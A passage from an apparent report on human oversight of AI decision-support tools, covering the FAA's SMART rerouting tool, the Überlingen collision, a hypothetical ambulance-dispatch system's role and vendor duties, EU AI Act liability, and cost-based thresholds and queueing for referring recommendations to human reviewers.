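On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to all 22 en route centres, which control aircraft between airports. According to FAA figures reported by Ryan, SMART had contributed to 180 reroutes since September, which saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel each. That comes to about 30 hours of flying time saved, from fewer than four reroutes a day.

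These figures cover only the recommendations that people used, not those that the specialists, the Command Center or local managers rejected. They also don't show how many accepted recommendations turned out to be wrong, so we can't use them to calculate how often people caught a bad one. Any delay that the reroutes caused to other flights is left out too. The savings are a reason to keep testing SMART, but they are not evidence that the people checking it would stop a bad recommendation.

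In a statement at the launch, quoted in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had taken no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation. It said it therefore could not speak to the tool's effect on the workforce. Buckendorf would presumably answer that SMART is for traffic managers, who plan the flow of aircraft, rather than for controllers. But controllers have to handle the traffic that a plan produces, and Gaube and colleagues' template relies on experienced controllers to test such tools and collect their recurring errors.

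On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART. They wanted to see its safety evaluations, including how it would perform in severe weather or during an equipment outage, and the standards it would have to meet before any expansion. AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* reports that they also asked who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to a safety incident. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* quotes their claim, based on unnamed sources, that front-line safety workers had learned of the launch "mere days in advance or not at all". Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate.

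After the expansion, 24 House Democrats wrote again on 24 November. They asked what data had justified it and what backup existed if SMART failed, and they cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised concerns. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that the FAA declined to comment and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly.

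MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* describes the FAA's fullest public answer, which Bedford gave at a House hearing on 1 December. He said that SMART ran separately from the systems in towers and en route centres, the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the effort, and the agency had expanded the tool because aviation stakeholders wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region. When Representative Hank Johnson pressed him for the benchmarks that would show whether SMART was ready to expand, Bedford did not identify any. Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* reports that transportation officials have also said phased testing, staff training and assessments came before the expansion.

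The FAA expanded SMART 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, and was still validating it three weeks later. Because SMART is a planning tool with several human reviewers and no link to controllers' systems, the risk of a collision may be low enough to justify less testing before wider use. But that depends on the reviewers rejecting bad recommendations, and the FAA has published no evidence of how well they do that.

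The nationwide ground stop of 13 November should not count against SMART. It lasted nearly five hours and came three days after the expansion, but the FAA and the vendor both said SMART did not cause it. Bedford told Congress that a contractor's technician had forced through a router change on a faulty fibre-optic line, and that the resulting flood of signals shut the network down, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

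### Duties that the FAA has not publicly assigned

The FAA has said that local managers may decline a recommendation and that controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart. It has not said publicly who is responsible for other duties, though internal procedures may cover some of them.

No one has yet publicly answered the lawmakers' question about responsibility. Controllers are responsible for the last step, keeping aircraft apart, but a bad plan might have overloaded a controller's sector an hour earlier. The specialist who forwarded the plan, the manager who accepted it and the company that built the model would all have contributed to the overload.

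It is also unclear who may suspend SMART altogether. A manager can refuse one recommendation, but after seeing five bad ones in a morning, the manager needs to know whether the centre can stop using the tool or must ask the Command Center. Bedford's embedded safety officer might have that power or might only advise. It matters whom that officer answers to, because the template calls for a clear separation between compliance and operational roles, and the FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates aviation safety.

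The FAA also has not explained who must be told when a centre refuses a recommendation. Suppose one centre rejects the western route around the storm and the next centre accepts it. Each choice may be sensible alone, but the twelve flights could reach the boundary between the two centres with no agreed route across it. If nobody tells the specialists why the first centre refused, they may send it the same recommendation the next day.

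The FAA's existing rules partly settle whose decision prevails. *Section 2. Organizational Responsibilities* gives the Command Center final approval of traffic measures that involve more than one facility, while local units may still adjust the flow within their own. But in a statement quoted by MeriTalk, the FAA also says that local leaders can "accept or pass on" SMART's suggestions. The two positions are compatible if a recommendation stays optional until the Command Center turns it into a formal measure, though a local manager would need to know when that has happened.

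### Überlingen and the need for a precedence rule

A precedence rule sets in advance which instruction to follow when two conflict. Traffic planners who disagree about a storm usually have time to telephone each other, but two flight crews on a collision course over southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002 had less than a minute to act.

A Tupolev passenger jet with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near the town of Überlingen. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled that airspace from Zurich, where one controller was working two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning on his radar screen and his main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call Zurich but could not get through.

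Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows rules written by engineers and uses no machine learning. Each unit tracks the signals of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will come too close. If a collision threatens, the two units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

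| Approximate seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports that it is descending on TCAS's instruction |
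| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, the co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know what instructions either crew had received from TCAS, and he was handling another aircraft on a different frequency when the Boeing's crew made their report. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

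In its May 2004 report, Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew kept descending after a TCAS instruction to climb. It also identified underlying causes. Skyguide's management had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while the other rested. International and national rules on TCAS, along with the manuals of manufacturers and airlines, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev crew's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection, alongside the crew's own lookout, and TCAS as an additional aid.

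This collision would probably have been prevented if both crews had given priority to the same source, whether TCAS or the controller. One aircraft would have climbed and the other descended if both crews had obeyed TCAS. If both had put the controller first, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. The danger arose because the crews resolved the same conflict by different rules and neither could see which rule the other was using.

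In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who hears that a crew is responding to TCAS must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Engineers later improved TCAS so that it reversed its instructions more reliably when one aircraft moved the wrong way.

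The new rule puts a machine's advice above a person's instruction for reasons specific to the situation. TCAS had fresher information than the controller's radar, and it coordinated both aircraft, whereas the controller had spoken to only one. It also does a single narrow job, by rules that engineers can inspect and test, and its precedence lasts for seconds. An AI system that recommends hospitals from a status feed half an hour old has none of these advantages. But Überlingen suggests that a precedence rule for people should give the final say to whoever has the best current information about the point in dispute, and that everyone involved must know this in advance.

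### Who may do what at Westbay

Westbay applies that principle by splitting the choice of hospital between two people. The hospital coordinator has the final say on what each hospital can treat, and the dispatcher chooses among the hospitals that remain. If they disagree about whether the General can take a stroke patient, the coordinator's answer stands and they leave any argument until the ambulance has left. The one exception is that a paramedic whose patient stops breathing may go to the nearest emergency department, whatever the screen shows or the coordinator says.

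Suspending the tool needs a different rule. Either organisation's supervisor may suspend it for both, but both must agree before it restarts. This rule favours stopping, but working without the tool takes longer. If choosing a vehicle and a hospital by hand takes two minutes longer than using a recommendation, a full day without the tool adds about 33 hours of work for ten operators who have 80 hours between them. Supervisors should therefore be able to suspend one function, such as destinations for stroke patients, and leave the rest running.

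The table also adds the post of system manager, a named person whom both organisations appoint to look after the tool. Every post needs a deputy on each shift. On the night of the collision, Skyguide had two controllers on duty but only one at the screens. The contract would have to bind the vendor to the terms in its row, and the supervisors would need time limits for answering a request to suspend.

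| Role | Accept a recommendation | Reject a recommendation | Suspend the tool | Change its settings | Whom they must tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher (ambulance service) | Yes: vehicles and destinations | Yes, at once | No, but may ask a supervisor | No | The crew and the hospital coordinator, of any change of destination |
| Hospital coordinator (hospital group) | Yes: transfers between hospitals | Yes: transfers, and any hospital that cannot treat the patient | No, but may ask a supervisor | No, but may correct any hospital's status | The dispatchers, of any change in what a hospital can treat |
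| Paramedic | No | Yes, if the patient's condition requires it | No | No | The dispatcher, who tells the receiving hospital |
| Hospital site manager | No | Only by closing a unit | No | No, but may correct their own hospital's status | The hospital coordinator, immediately |
| Supervisor (one in each organisation) | Yes, when covering a desk | Yes | Yes, for both organisations | No | The other supervisor, all operators and the system manager |
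| System manager (joint appointment) | No | No | Yes | Yes, after testing and with both organisations' approval | Both supervisors and all operators, before a change takes effect |
| Vendor's engineer | No | No | No, but must report a fault that may require it | Only at the system manager's written request | The system manager, of every fault and every proposed change |
| Compliance officer (one in each organisation) | No | No | May order it | May order a change, which the system manager carries out | Both organisations' managers and, where the law requires it, the regulator |

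With these duties in place, the General's site manager would close the hospital to stroke patients at 13:50 and call the coordinator, who would tell the dispatchers. When the system recommended the General at 14:05, the dispatcher would reject the recommendation and send the crew to St Anne's. If the site manager was too busy with the broken scanner to call, the dispatcher would not know about the problem, so the site manager's deputy needs the same duty to call.

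## Dividing duties between the operating organisation and the vendor

Westbay's vendor may not suspend the tool, and may change a setting only when the system manager asks. Because the vendor's engineers understand the model better than anyone in the control room, this arrangement is safe only if their knowledge reaches the people who make those decisions.

### Matching duties to knowledge

The vendor knows how it built the model, how it tested it and where it has failed for other customers. Those failures can reveal faults that a single centre would probably miss. Suppose the vendor supplies 30 control centres of Westbay's size, and one recommendation in 50,000 goes wrong because the software confuses two hospitals with similar names. Westbay would see the fault about once every 50 days, and its staff would probably take it for a one-off. The 30 centres together would see it about 18 times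 a month. If they all report it, the vendor can recognise the fault before most of its customers have seen it once.

The operating organisations know that the General's scanner is broken, how many crews are on shift and what a 15-minute delay does to a stroke patient. They also answer to the public for the result, which matters when a choice trades one harm against another. For alerts like those in the Copenhagen trial, a vendor can calculate how many extra emergency responses each threshold would produce for every additional cardiac arrest recognised. Whether the extra responses are worthwhile depends on how many ambulances the service has and who else is waiting for one, so the service should choose the threshold.

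The same reasoning settles most of the other duties.

| Duty | Vendor | Operating organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and known limits | States both in writing, including conditions it has not tested | Keeps the tool within them and reports local conditions they leave out |
| Thresholds | Calculates what each setting would catch and miss | Chooses the setting |
| Model updates | Proposes and explains them, and tests them on its own data | Tests them on local data, then approves or refuses them |
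| Training | Teaches how the tool works and how it has failed elsewhere | Teaches local procedures and gives staff practice without the tool |
| Support | Answers whenever the tool is in use | Names the people who may call |
| Fault notices | Tells every customer about a fault found at any of them | Tells the vendor about every suspected fault |
| Switching off AI features | Builds the switch and keeps the rest of the software working | Decides when to use it |

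A vendor help desk that opens from nine to five on weekdays covers only 40 of the week's 168 hours. An ambulance service that uses the tool around the clock would have no expert help for about three-quarters of that time.

### What to demand of a vendor

In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, published guidance with seven partner agencies on using AI in operational technology. The term covers systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, dam gates and power lines. Westbay's software only sends messages to crews, so it falls outside a strict reading, but the advice on vendors suits it well. The agencies tell operators of critical infrastructure to seek:

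- a contract that describes every AI feature in the product
- a list of the software's components, with details of who supplied the AI models and where they run
- notice if the vendor finds any indication that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- a policy on how the vendor may use operational data, including for training
- an answer on whether the product can run on site, without a constant connection to the vendor
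- written conditions for disabling and enabling AI features, with the operator in control.

The notice of improper advice goes further than ordinary security disclosure, which covers flaws an attacker could exploit, because an AI system can give bad advice with no attacker involved. Taken literally, this contract term is unworkable. Westbay's tool makes 20 wrong recommendations a day, so its vendor always has an indication that it can give improper advice. A usable contract would require notice of any fault that recurs in conditions the vendor can describe, especially if a front-line operator could not see it on the screen. It would also need a deadline, which the agencies do not suggest. Westbay might ask for a telephone call within an hour if the fault could harm a patient that day, and a written notice by the next working day otherwise.

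Being able to disable a feature is of little use if everything else stops with it. If the same module ranks the hospitals and sends messages to crews, switching off the ranking leaves dispatchers with only the radio. CISA and its partners recommend a failsafe that returns the work to conventional automation or to people when performance crosses set thresholds. At Westbay, the map, the hospital list and the messaging should keep working without the AI, and staff should test this before they need it. The agencies are stricter about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

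All of this is voluntary, and a single control centre may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. A vendor with 30 customers can more easily refuse special terms to one of them than to all 30. The agencies offer no evidence that operators with such contracts have fewer accidents, so the case for the terms rests on the fact that an operator cannot act on a fault it has not heard about.

### The EU's AI Act

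In the European Union, the AI Act will make some of these terms law by imposing duties on both sides when a system counts as "high-risk". *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, in RGPD's wording, requires the vendor to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output, and to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, maintenance, and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to automation bias, disregarding or reversing an output, and stopping the system. The vendor either builds in these oversight measures or identifies those that the deployer should carry out.

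The European Commission's online copy of *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the vendor and the regulator without undue delay. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives.

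Deployers are responsible for the relevance of input data to the extent that they control it. At Westbay, the hospital group runs the status feed, so it would have that duty. Article 26 has no rule for dividing the remaining duties between two deployers who share one system, so the ambulance service and the hospital group would have to agree on the division themselves.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. If the hospital group used a bed-planning tool to rank emergency patients, it would take on a vendor's duties. The original vendor would then have to hand over technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should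 turn its tool into a high-risk system.

Those details of the handover come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to later dates that depend on the kind of system.

| System | Treatment under the Act | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
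| Ambulance dispatch and emergency patient triage | High-risk use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component in running an electricity grid | High-risk use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic software in a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk product under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Air traffic control tool | Aviation rules, which must take some of the Act's requirements into account | No date in the Act |

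The grid entry depends on the meaning of "safety component". Under the Omnibus, a tool used only for efficiency or convenience is not one, and the vendor's stated purpose decides whether a tool has a safety function. This gives vendors a reason to describe their products as efficiency tools. The European Union closed most of this loophole with a second rule, which counts any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component, regardless of its other purposes.

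Aviation keeps its own regulators and procedures. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. That section includes Articles 13 and 14, which require clear instructions and human oversight, but not Articles 25 and 26, which divide duties between suppliers and users and are in the next section. European aviation rules should therefore come to reflect the first two articles, while aviation law and the contract still determine how a supplier and an air traffic service split their duties. None of this binds the FAA or the American supplier of SMART in the United States.

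The high-risk duties apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor could therefore have a reason to delay a major improvement. The Omnibus also softened the duty to train, so vendors and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

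### Liability for defective software

The AI Act lets regulators fine a vendor, but it does not provide compensation for an injured patient. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, does so for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers had long disputed whether software counted as a product under the old directive of 1985. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether the customer installs it or uses it online.

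An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not show that the vendor was careless. Courts can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. The vendor also remains liable for defects introduced by its later updates, and for harm caused by failing to supply an update needed for safety. It cannot use a contract with its customer to avoid liability to the injured person. Its liability to that person is not reduced if someone else, such as a dispatcher, also made a mistake, though the vendor may try to recover part of the money from the dispatcher's employer.

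The stroke patient who went to the General would still have a difficult case. His lawyers could argue that dispatch software which hides how old a hospital's status information is is less safe than the public may expect. The vendor would answer that its product worked as designed and that the hospital group supplied the wrong data. The patient would also have to prove that 15 minutes made his condition worse. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so an ambulance service that lost money through a faulty update would have to rely on its contract or on national law.

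### The moral crumple zone

A court may divide liability carefully, but colleagues, newspapers and prosecutors look first at the person who was operating the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

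One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which involved conventional controls. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the panel had gone out, but that showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. They reduced the emergency cooling, and early accounts blamed human error. Westbay's dispatcher was in a similar position when the screen listed the General as open. The log would record the dispatcher's acceptance, but not the vendor's decision to leave the age of the status off the screen.

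Elish's cases show that operators can be blamed for failures they had little control over, a pattern she calls the "moral crumple zone". She chose the cases to illustrate this pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. They also don't rule out that some blamed operators are at fault. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and brought no criminal case against the company. This looks like a moral crumple zone, but the driver was also able to watch the road and could have done so.

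### Restricted choices and felt responsibility

An experiment with a simulated delivery drone examined how responsible operators feel. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reported the results on motivation and performance, and *Don't blame me* reported those on responsibility. The researchers analysed data from 274 people recruited online. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of a drone flying. After 30 seconds, a sound announced a problem, such as a low battery or strong wind. When the video ended, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

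A simulated AI system greyed out some of the actions. Depending on their group, participants could select all six, four, two or one. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

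Faas and colleagues found that people with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, with no significant differences among those three groups. As expected, people with one option also made more accurate decisions, since the only action offered was correct. Cutting the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants in every group could refuse all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. People with one option also felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, and these effects grew as the task went on.

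The results are less clear on whether people shifted the blame to the software. The abstract of *Don't blame me* reports no change in how responsible participants held the AI, but its results section reports a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ.

The final video makes the main result more troubling, because no available action could have saved that drone. People with six options had no more power over it than people with one, yet they felt more responsible. This resembles a crumple zone from the operator's own point of view, in which the appearance of choice is enough to make people accept blame. However, participants with several options had made more mistakes in the earlier rounds, which may also explain why they felt more responsible. The experiment also measured how people judged themselves,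 whereas Elish writes about how others judge them, and nobody was flying a real drone.

Even so, the result matters for contracts. When a vendor's software shows a dispatcher only one of several hospitals, the vendor and the managers who approved that design have made most of the decision. The dispatcher may reasonably feel that the decision belongs to someone else, and the contract should not describe it as the dispatcher's.

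### When customers misuse the tool

Vendors, too, can fairly complain that customers use tools in ways the vendor never intended, skip the training or change the settings, and then report a fault in the product. Suppose Westbay's tool had come with a warning for any hospital status more than 15 minutes old, and managers had raised the limit to 45 minutes. The General's status was 20 minutes old at the time of the stroke call, so the dispatcher would have seen a warning only under the original setting.

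The vendor could rightly say that its original warning would have caught the problem. But the status feed refreshes every 30 minutes, so that warning would have been on half the time for every hospital, and dispatchers would soon have learned to ignore it. A vendor that knew the refresh rate should have expected somebody to raise the warning limit, and should have offered a faster feed or a better warning before the tool went live.

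Whoever changes a setting should be responsible for the change, provided the vendor has explained what the setting does and which values it has tested. The vendor can block any values that are dangerous. Both sides also need a dated record of who changed what, so that they don't have to rely on memory in a dispute after an accident.

Vendors can also abuse the misuse argument by writing instructions that nobody could follow. If Westbay's instructions required operators to spend a minute verifying each recommendation, the day's 1,000 checks would take nearly 17 hours of staff time. Operators would skip many of them on a busy day, and after an accident the vendor could point to the breach. Because Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions, an operating organisation should test them on a real shift before it signs the contract. The Product Liability Directive gives vendors some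 reason to write realistic instructions, since its recitals count some misuse as reasonably foreseeable use, such as mistakes caused by lapses of concentration.

### An overnight update

Westbay's vendor installs a new version of the model overnight without telling anyone. In the vendor's tests, on data from all its customers, the new version made fewer errors than the old one. Wrong recommendations at Westbay also fall, from 20 a day to 16. Ten of the old daily errors no longer occur, but there are six new ones because the model now recommends sending some children with burns to a hospital whose burns unit treats only adults.

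Operators know the old kinds of error and still catch 60% of the ten that remain each day, so they miss four. They are not looking for the new kind, and if they catch only 30% of those, they miss about four more. About eight wrong recommendations a day therefore get past them, the same as before the update, but half of these now affect injured children. If someone had warned the operators and they had caught 60% of the new errors too, they would have missed between six and seven in total.

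A better process starts with a written proposal from the vendor, which explains what has changed and why. The system manager then runs both versions on the past 30 days of calls, on a separate test system. This follows the advice of CISA and its partners to test AI away from live equipment first. The two versions might disagree on 600 of 30,000 recommendations. The new version might correct an old error in 300 of these and make a new one in 180, while either answer would do in the other 120. Experienced dispatchers could review all 600 in ten hours, at a minute each, and they would soon notice the burns cases. They might well miss a fault that occurs once in 50,000 recommendations, so the vendor's duty to send fault notices continues after the test.

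The system manager takes the results to both organisations, which can refuse the update or accept it with burns cases switched off until the vendor has fixed how the system handles them. They should also agree on when to install it, preferably at a time such as ten on a weekday morning, when the vendor's engineers and the system manager are at work and can watch what happens. Before each shift first uses the new version, the system manager tells the dispatchers and hospital coordinators which recommendations will look different and which errors to expect. People returning from leave need the same briefing.

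If something still goes wrong, a supervisor can suspend the affected function at once, and the system manager or the deputy on shift can restore the old version. The vendor must keep that version ready for an agreed period, perhaps 90 days, and let Westbay practise switching back to it. Without the old version, the only alternative to a bad model might be a full day of manual work. Vendors that run a single version for all their customers may resist this term because they would have to maintain two.

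The objection to a 30-day comparison is stronger for security fixes, because waiting would be reckless if attackers are already exploiting a flaw. The contract can let the vendor install an urgent security fix immediately, while notifying the system manager, but only if the fix doesn't change the recommendations. A fix that does change them has to go through a shortened test, or the supervisors can suspend the affected function until the full test is complete.

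An update may also change the system's legal position in the EU. A significant design change ends the extra time older systems have to comply, and if Westbay substantially modified the model, for instance by retraining it on local calls, Westbay could become the provider. It is not yet clear how much change is enough. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June. In the meantime, the contract should name who decides whether an update changes the system enough to have these effects, and who pays for a new assessment if it does.

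## When the system should refer a decision to a person

A referral sends a case to a person, or to a second person, for closer review. At Westbay, someone already takes at least a quick look at every recommendation, so a referral goes to one of two senior dispatchers, who spends about three minutes reviewing the recommendation before anyone can accept it. Westbay's two organisations choose the tool's thresholds, including the one that determines which recommendations are referred.

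### What should trigger a referral

| Trigger | Example at Westbay |
|---|---|
| High estimated chance of error | The caller's answers fit both a stroke and low blood sugar |
| Severe consequences | A wrong destination would delay treatment for a stroke |
| Unfamiliar input | A chemical leak produces calls unlike any in the training data |
| Conflict with another source | The status feed lists a hospital as open, but a crew has just radioed that it is turning patients away |
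| Irreversible action | The system recommends moving a patient on a ventilator to a hospital an hour away |

The system has to weigh the chance of an error together with its severity. A 1% chance of error hardly matters if the mistake would delay a crew by two minutes, but matters a great deal if a patient could lose the use of an arm. The system also needs a separate trigger for unfamiliar inputs, because a model's estimate of its own error is least reliable on cases unlike those it learned from.

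A conflict between sources can reveal an error even when the model's confidence is high. In a breast-screening study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any image that the AI scored above a set level went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement did better than conventional reading. Comparing sources works only if they are independent, and two screens that draw on the same status feed are not.

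Whether an action can be reversed affects when a person should review it, as well as whether they need to. An ambulance can turn round, so a crew can set off while the reviewer telephones the hospital. But a second long journey could kill a patient on a ventilator, so the review has to be finished before the crew leaves.

Confidence alone would probably not have triggered a referral in the stroke case, because nothing in the system's data counted against the General. A narrow rule would have caught it by referring any stroke destination whose status is more than 15 minutes old. If Westbay handles 12 suspected strokes a day and the feed refreshes every 30 minutes, this rule would produce about six referrals a day, and the hospital coordinator can settle each with a one-minute call. Applying the same limit to every emergency call would produce hundreds of referrals a day.

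### Chow's rule and a fallible reviewer

In 1970 C. K. Chow published the standard rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form of the rule, which is to decline when the expected loss from answering is at least as large as the loss from declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining. The classifier should then answer only if it is more than 80% sure. It should answer whether it is 88% or 96% sure, so the probabilities need to be accurate mainly near the threshold.

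Chow's rule puts a price on declining but leaves out what happens next. In a control room, a person then makes the decision, and that person may let an error through or reject sound advice. To include these possibilities, let:

- p be the chance that the recommendation is wrong
- h be the reviewer's catch rate, and f the reviewer's false rejection rate
- Cw be the cost of a wrong action, Cr the cost of a review and Cf the cost of a false rejection.

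Assume that the dispatcher will accept anything the system does not refer. The expected cost without a review is then p·Cw. With a review, Westbay pays for the review itself, for the errors the reviewer misses and for the sound recommendations the reviewer rejects:

Cr + p·(1 − h)·Cw + (1 − p)·f·Cf

Referral is worthwhile when this is less than p·Cw, which simplifies to:

p·h·Cw > Cr + (1 − p)·f·Cf

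The left side is the harm that the review can be expected to prevent, and the right side is what the review costs. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > (Cr + f·Cf) / (h·Cw + f·Cf)

Suppose one review has a cost of 1 unit, a false rejection 10 and a wrong action 100. If reviewers do no better than the operators did earlier, with h = 0.6 and f = 0.05, the threshold is 1.5 / 60.5, or about 2.5%. A perfect reviewer, with h = 1 and f = 0, would lower it to 1 / 100, or 1%, the same threshold that Chow's rule gives.

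Westbay's average error rate is 2%, which lies between the two thresholds. A manager who assumed perfect reviewers would therefore refer everything and expect to gain 1,000 units a day. With the real reviewers, referring everything would catch 12 errors, worth 1,200 units, but the reviews would cost 1,000 units and the 49 false rejections another 490, for a net loss of 290. If the system could instead pick out 300 riskier recommendations that contain 15 of the 20 errors, reviewers would catch nine of those errors and wrongly reject about 14 sound recommendations, for a net gain of about 460 units. Referral therefore produces a net gain at Westbay only if the system is good at choosing what to refer.

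The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. It falls to 0.25% if a wrong action costs 1,000 units and rises to 12% if a wrong action costs 20. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining also varies from case to case. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold an economic quantity and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can change the threshold as the stakes rise.

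The reviewers' catch rate, h, is harder to estimate than the cost of their time, but a moderate error in it matters less. If h were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the threshold would be 3.7%. When the dispatcher also checks each recommendation, p should be the chance of an error that the dispatcher has missed, and h should be the reviewer's catch rate on those errors. That rate may well be lower if both look at the same screen.

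### Learning to defer

A person may be much better than the software on some cases and no better on others. Learning to defer is a method that uses records of people's past decisions to identify the cases where they do better. At Westbay, it might show that dispatchers outperform the software when roads are flooded but not when estimating night-time journeys. The system would then refer flooded-road cases to dispatchers and handle the night-time estimates itself, even if its own chance of error were the same for both.

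Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag developed it in 2020. These early versions trained the predictor and the referral rule together, according to *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026). *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most later work still pairs one model with one person and learns the rule in advance from labelled data. But a control room has several reviewers, who get tired, go off shift and fall behind.

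Recent work has begun to account for limits on experts' availability and performance. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of expert judgements needed to train a referral rule. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for changes in a reviewer's performance as work accumulates, and sets lower and upper limits on how much the system may refer. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a system in which the available experts change and their accuracy can drift from perfect to random.

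When tired reviewers catch fewer errors, h falls and the threshold in the formula rises, so the system refers fewer decisions and more errors go through unreviewed. A tired person's review is worth less, so the higher threshold is correct if staffing is fixed. But relieving the reviewer might be better than either raising the threshold or leaving it unchanged.

### When the reviewers are busy

If the system refers 300 cases in an eight-hour day and each takes three minutes to review, the reviews need 900 minutes. Two reviewers have 960 minutes between them, so they would be busy 94% of the time. Because cases do not arrive at even intervals, the reviewers would have too little spare time to catch up after a burst.

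The standard queueing model for two reviewers assumes that cases arrive at random, that reviews vary in length around their average and that people take cases in order. If s is the average length of a review and ρ is the share of time the reviewers are busy, then:

average wait = s·ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

With s = 3 minutes and ρ = 0.9375, the average wait is about 22 minutes.

| Referrals in eight hours | Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait | Cases that wait more than 15 minutes |
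|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 63% | 2 minutes | 1% |
| 250 | 2 | 78% | 5 minutes | 8% |
| 300 | 2 | 94% | 22 minutes | 49% |
| 300 | 3 | 63% | 1 minute | under 1% |

These are long-run averages. A queue that started the day empty would take many hours to get this bad, but an ambulance service runs all night, so its queue may never start the day empty.

Suppose a recommendation expires after 15 minutes because the vehicles have moved by then. With 300 referrals, about half would expire before a reviewer opened them, and reviewers would spend much of the day studying advice that nobody could use. If the software removed each case from the queue after 15 minutes, the other cases would be reviewed sooner. In the same model, about 17 cases a day would then expire unread, and the rest would wait five to six minutes on average.

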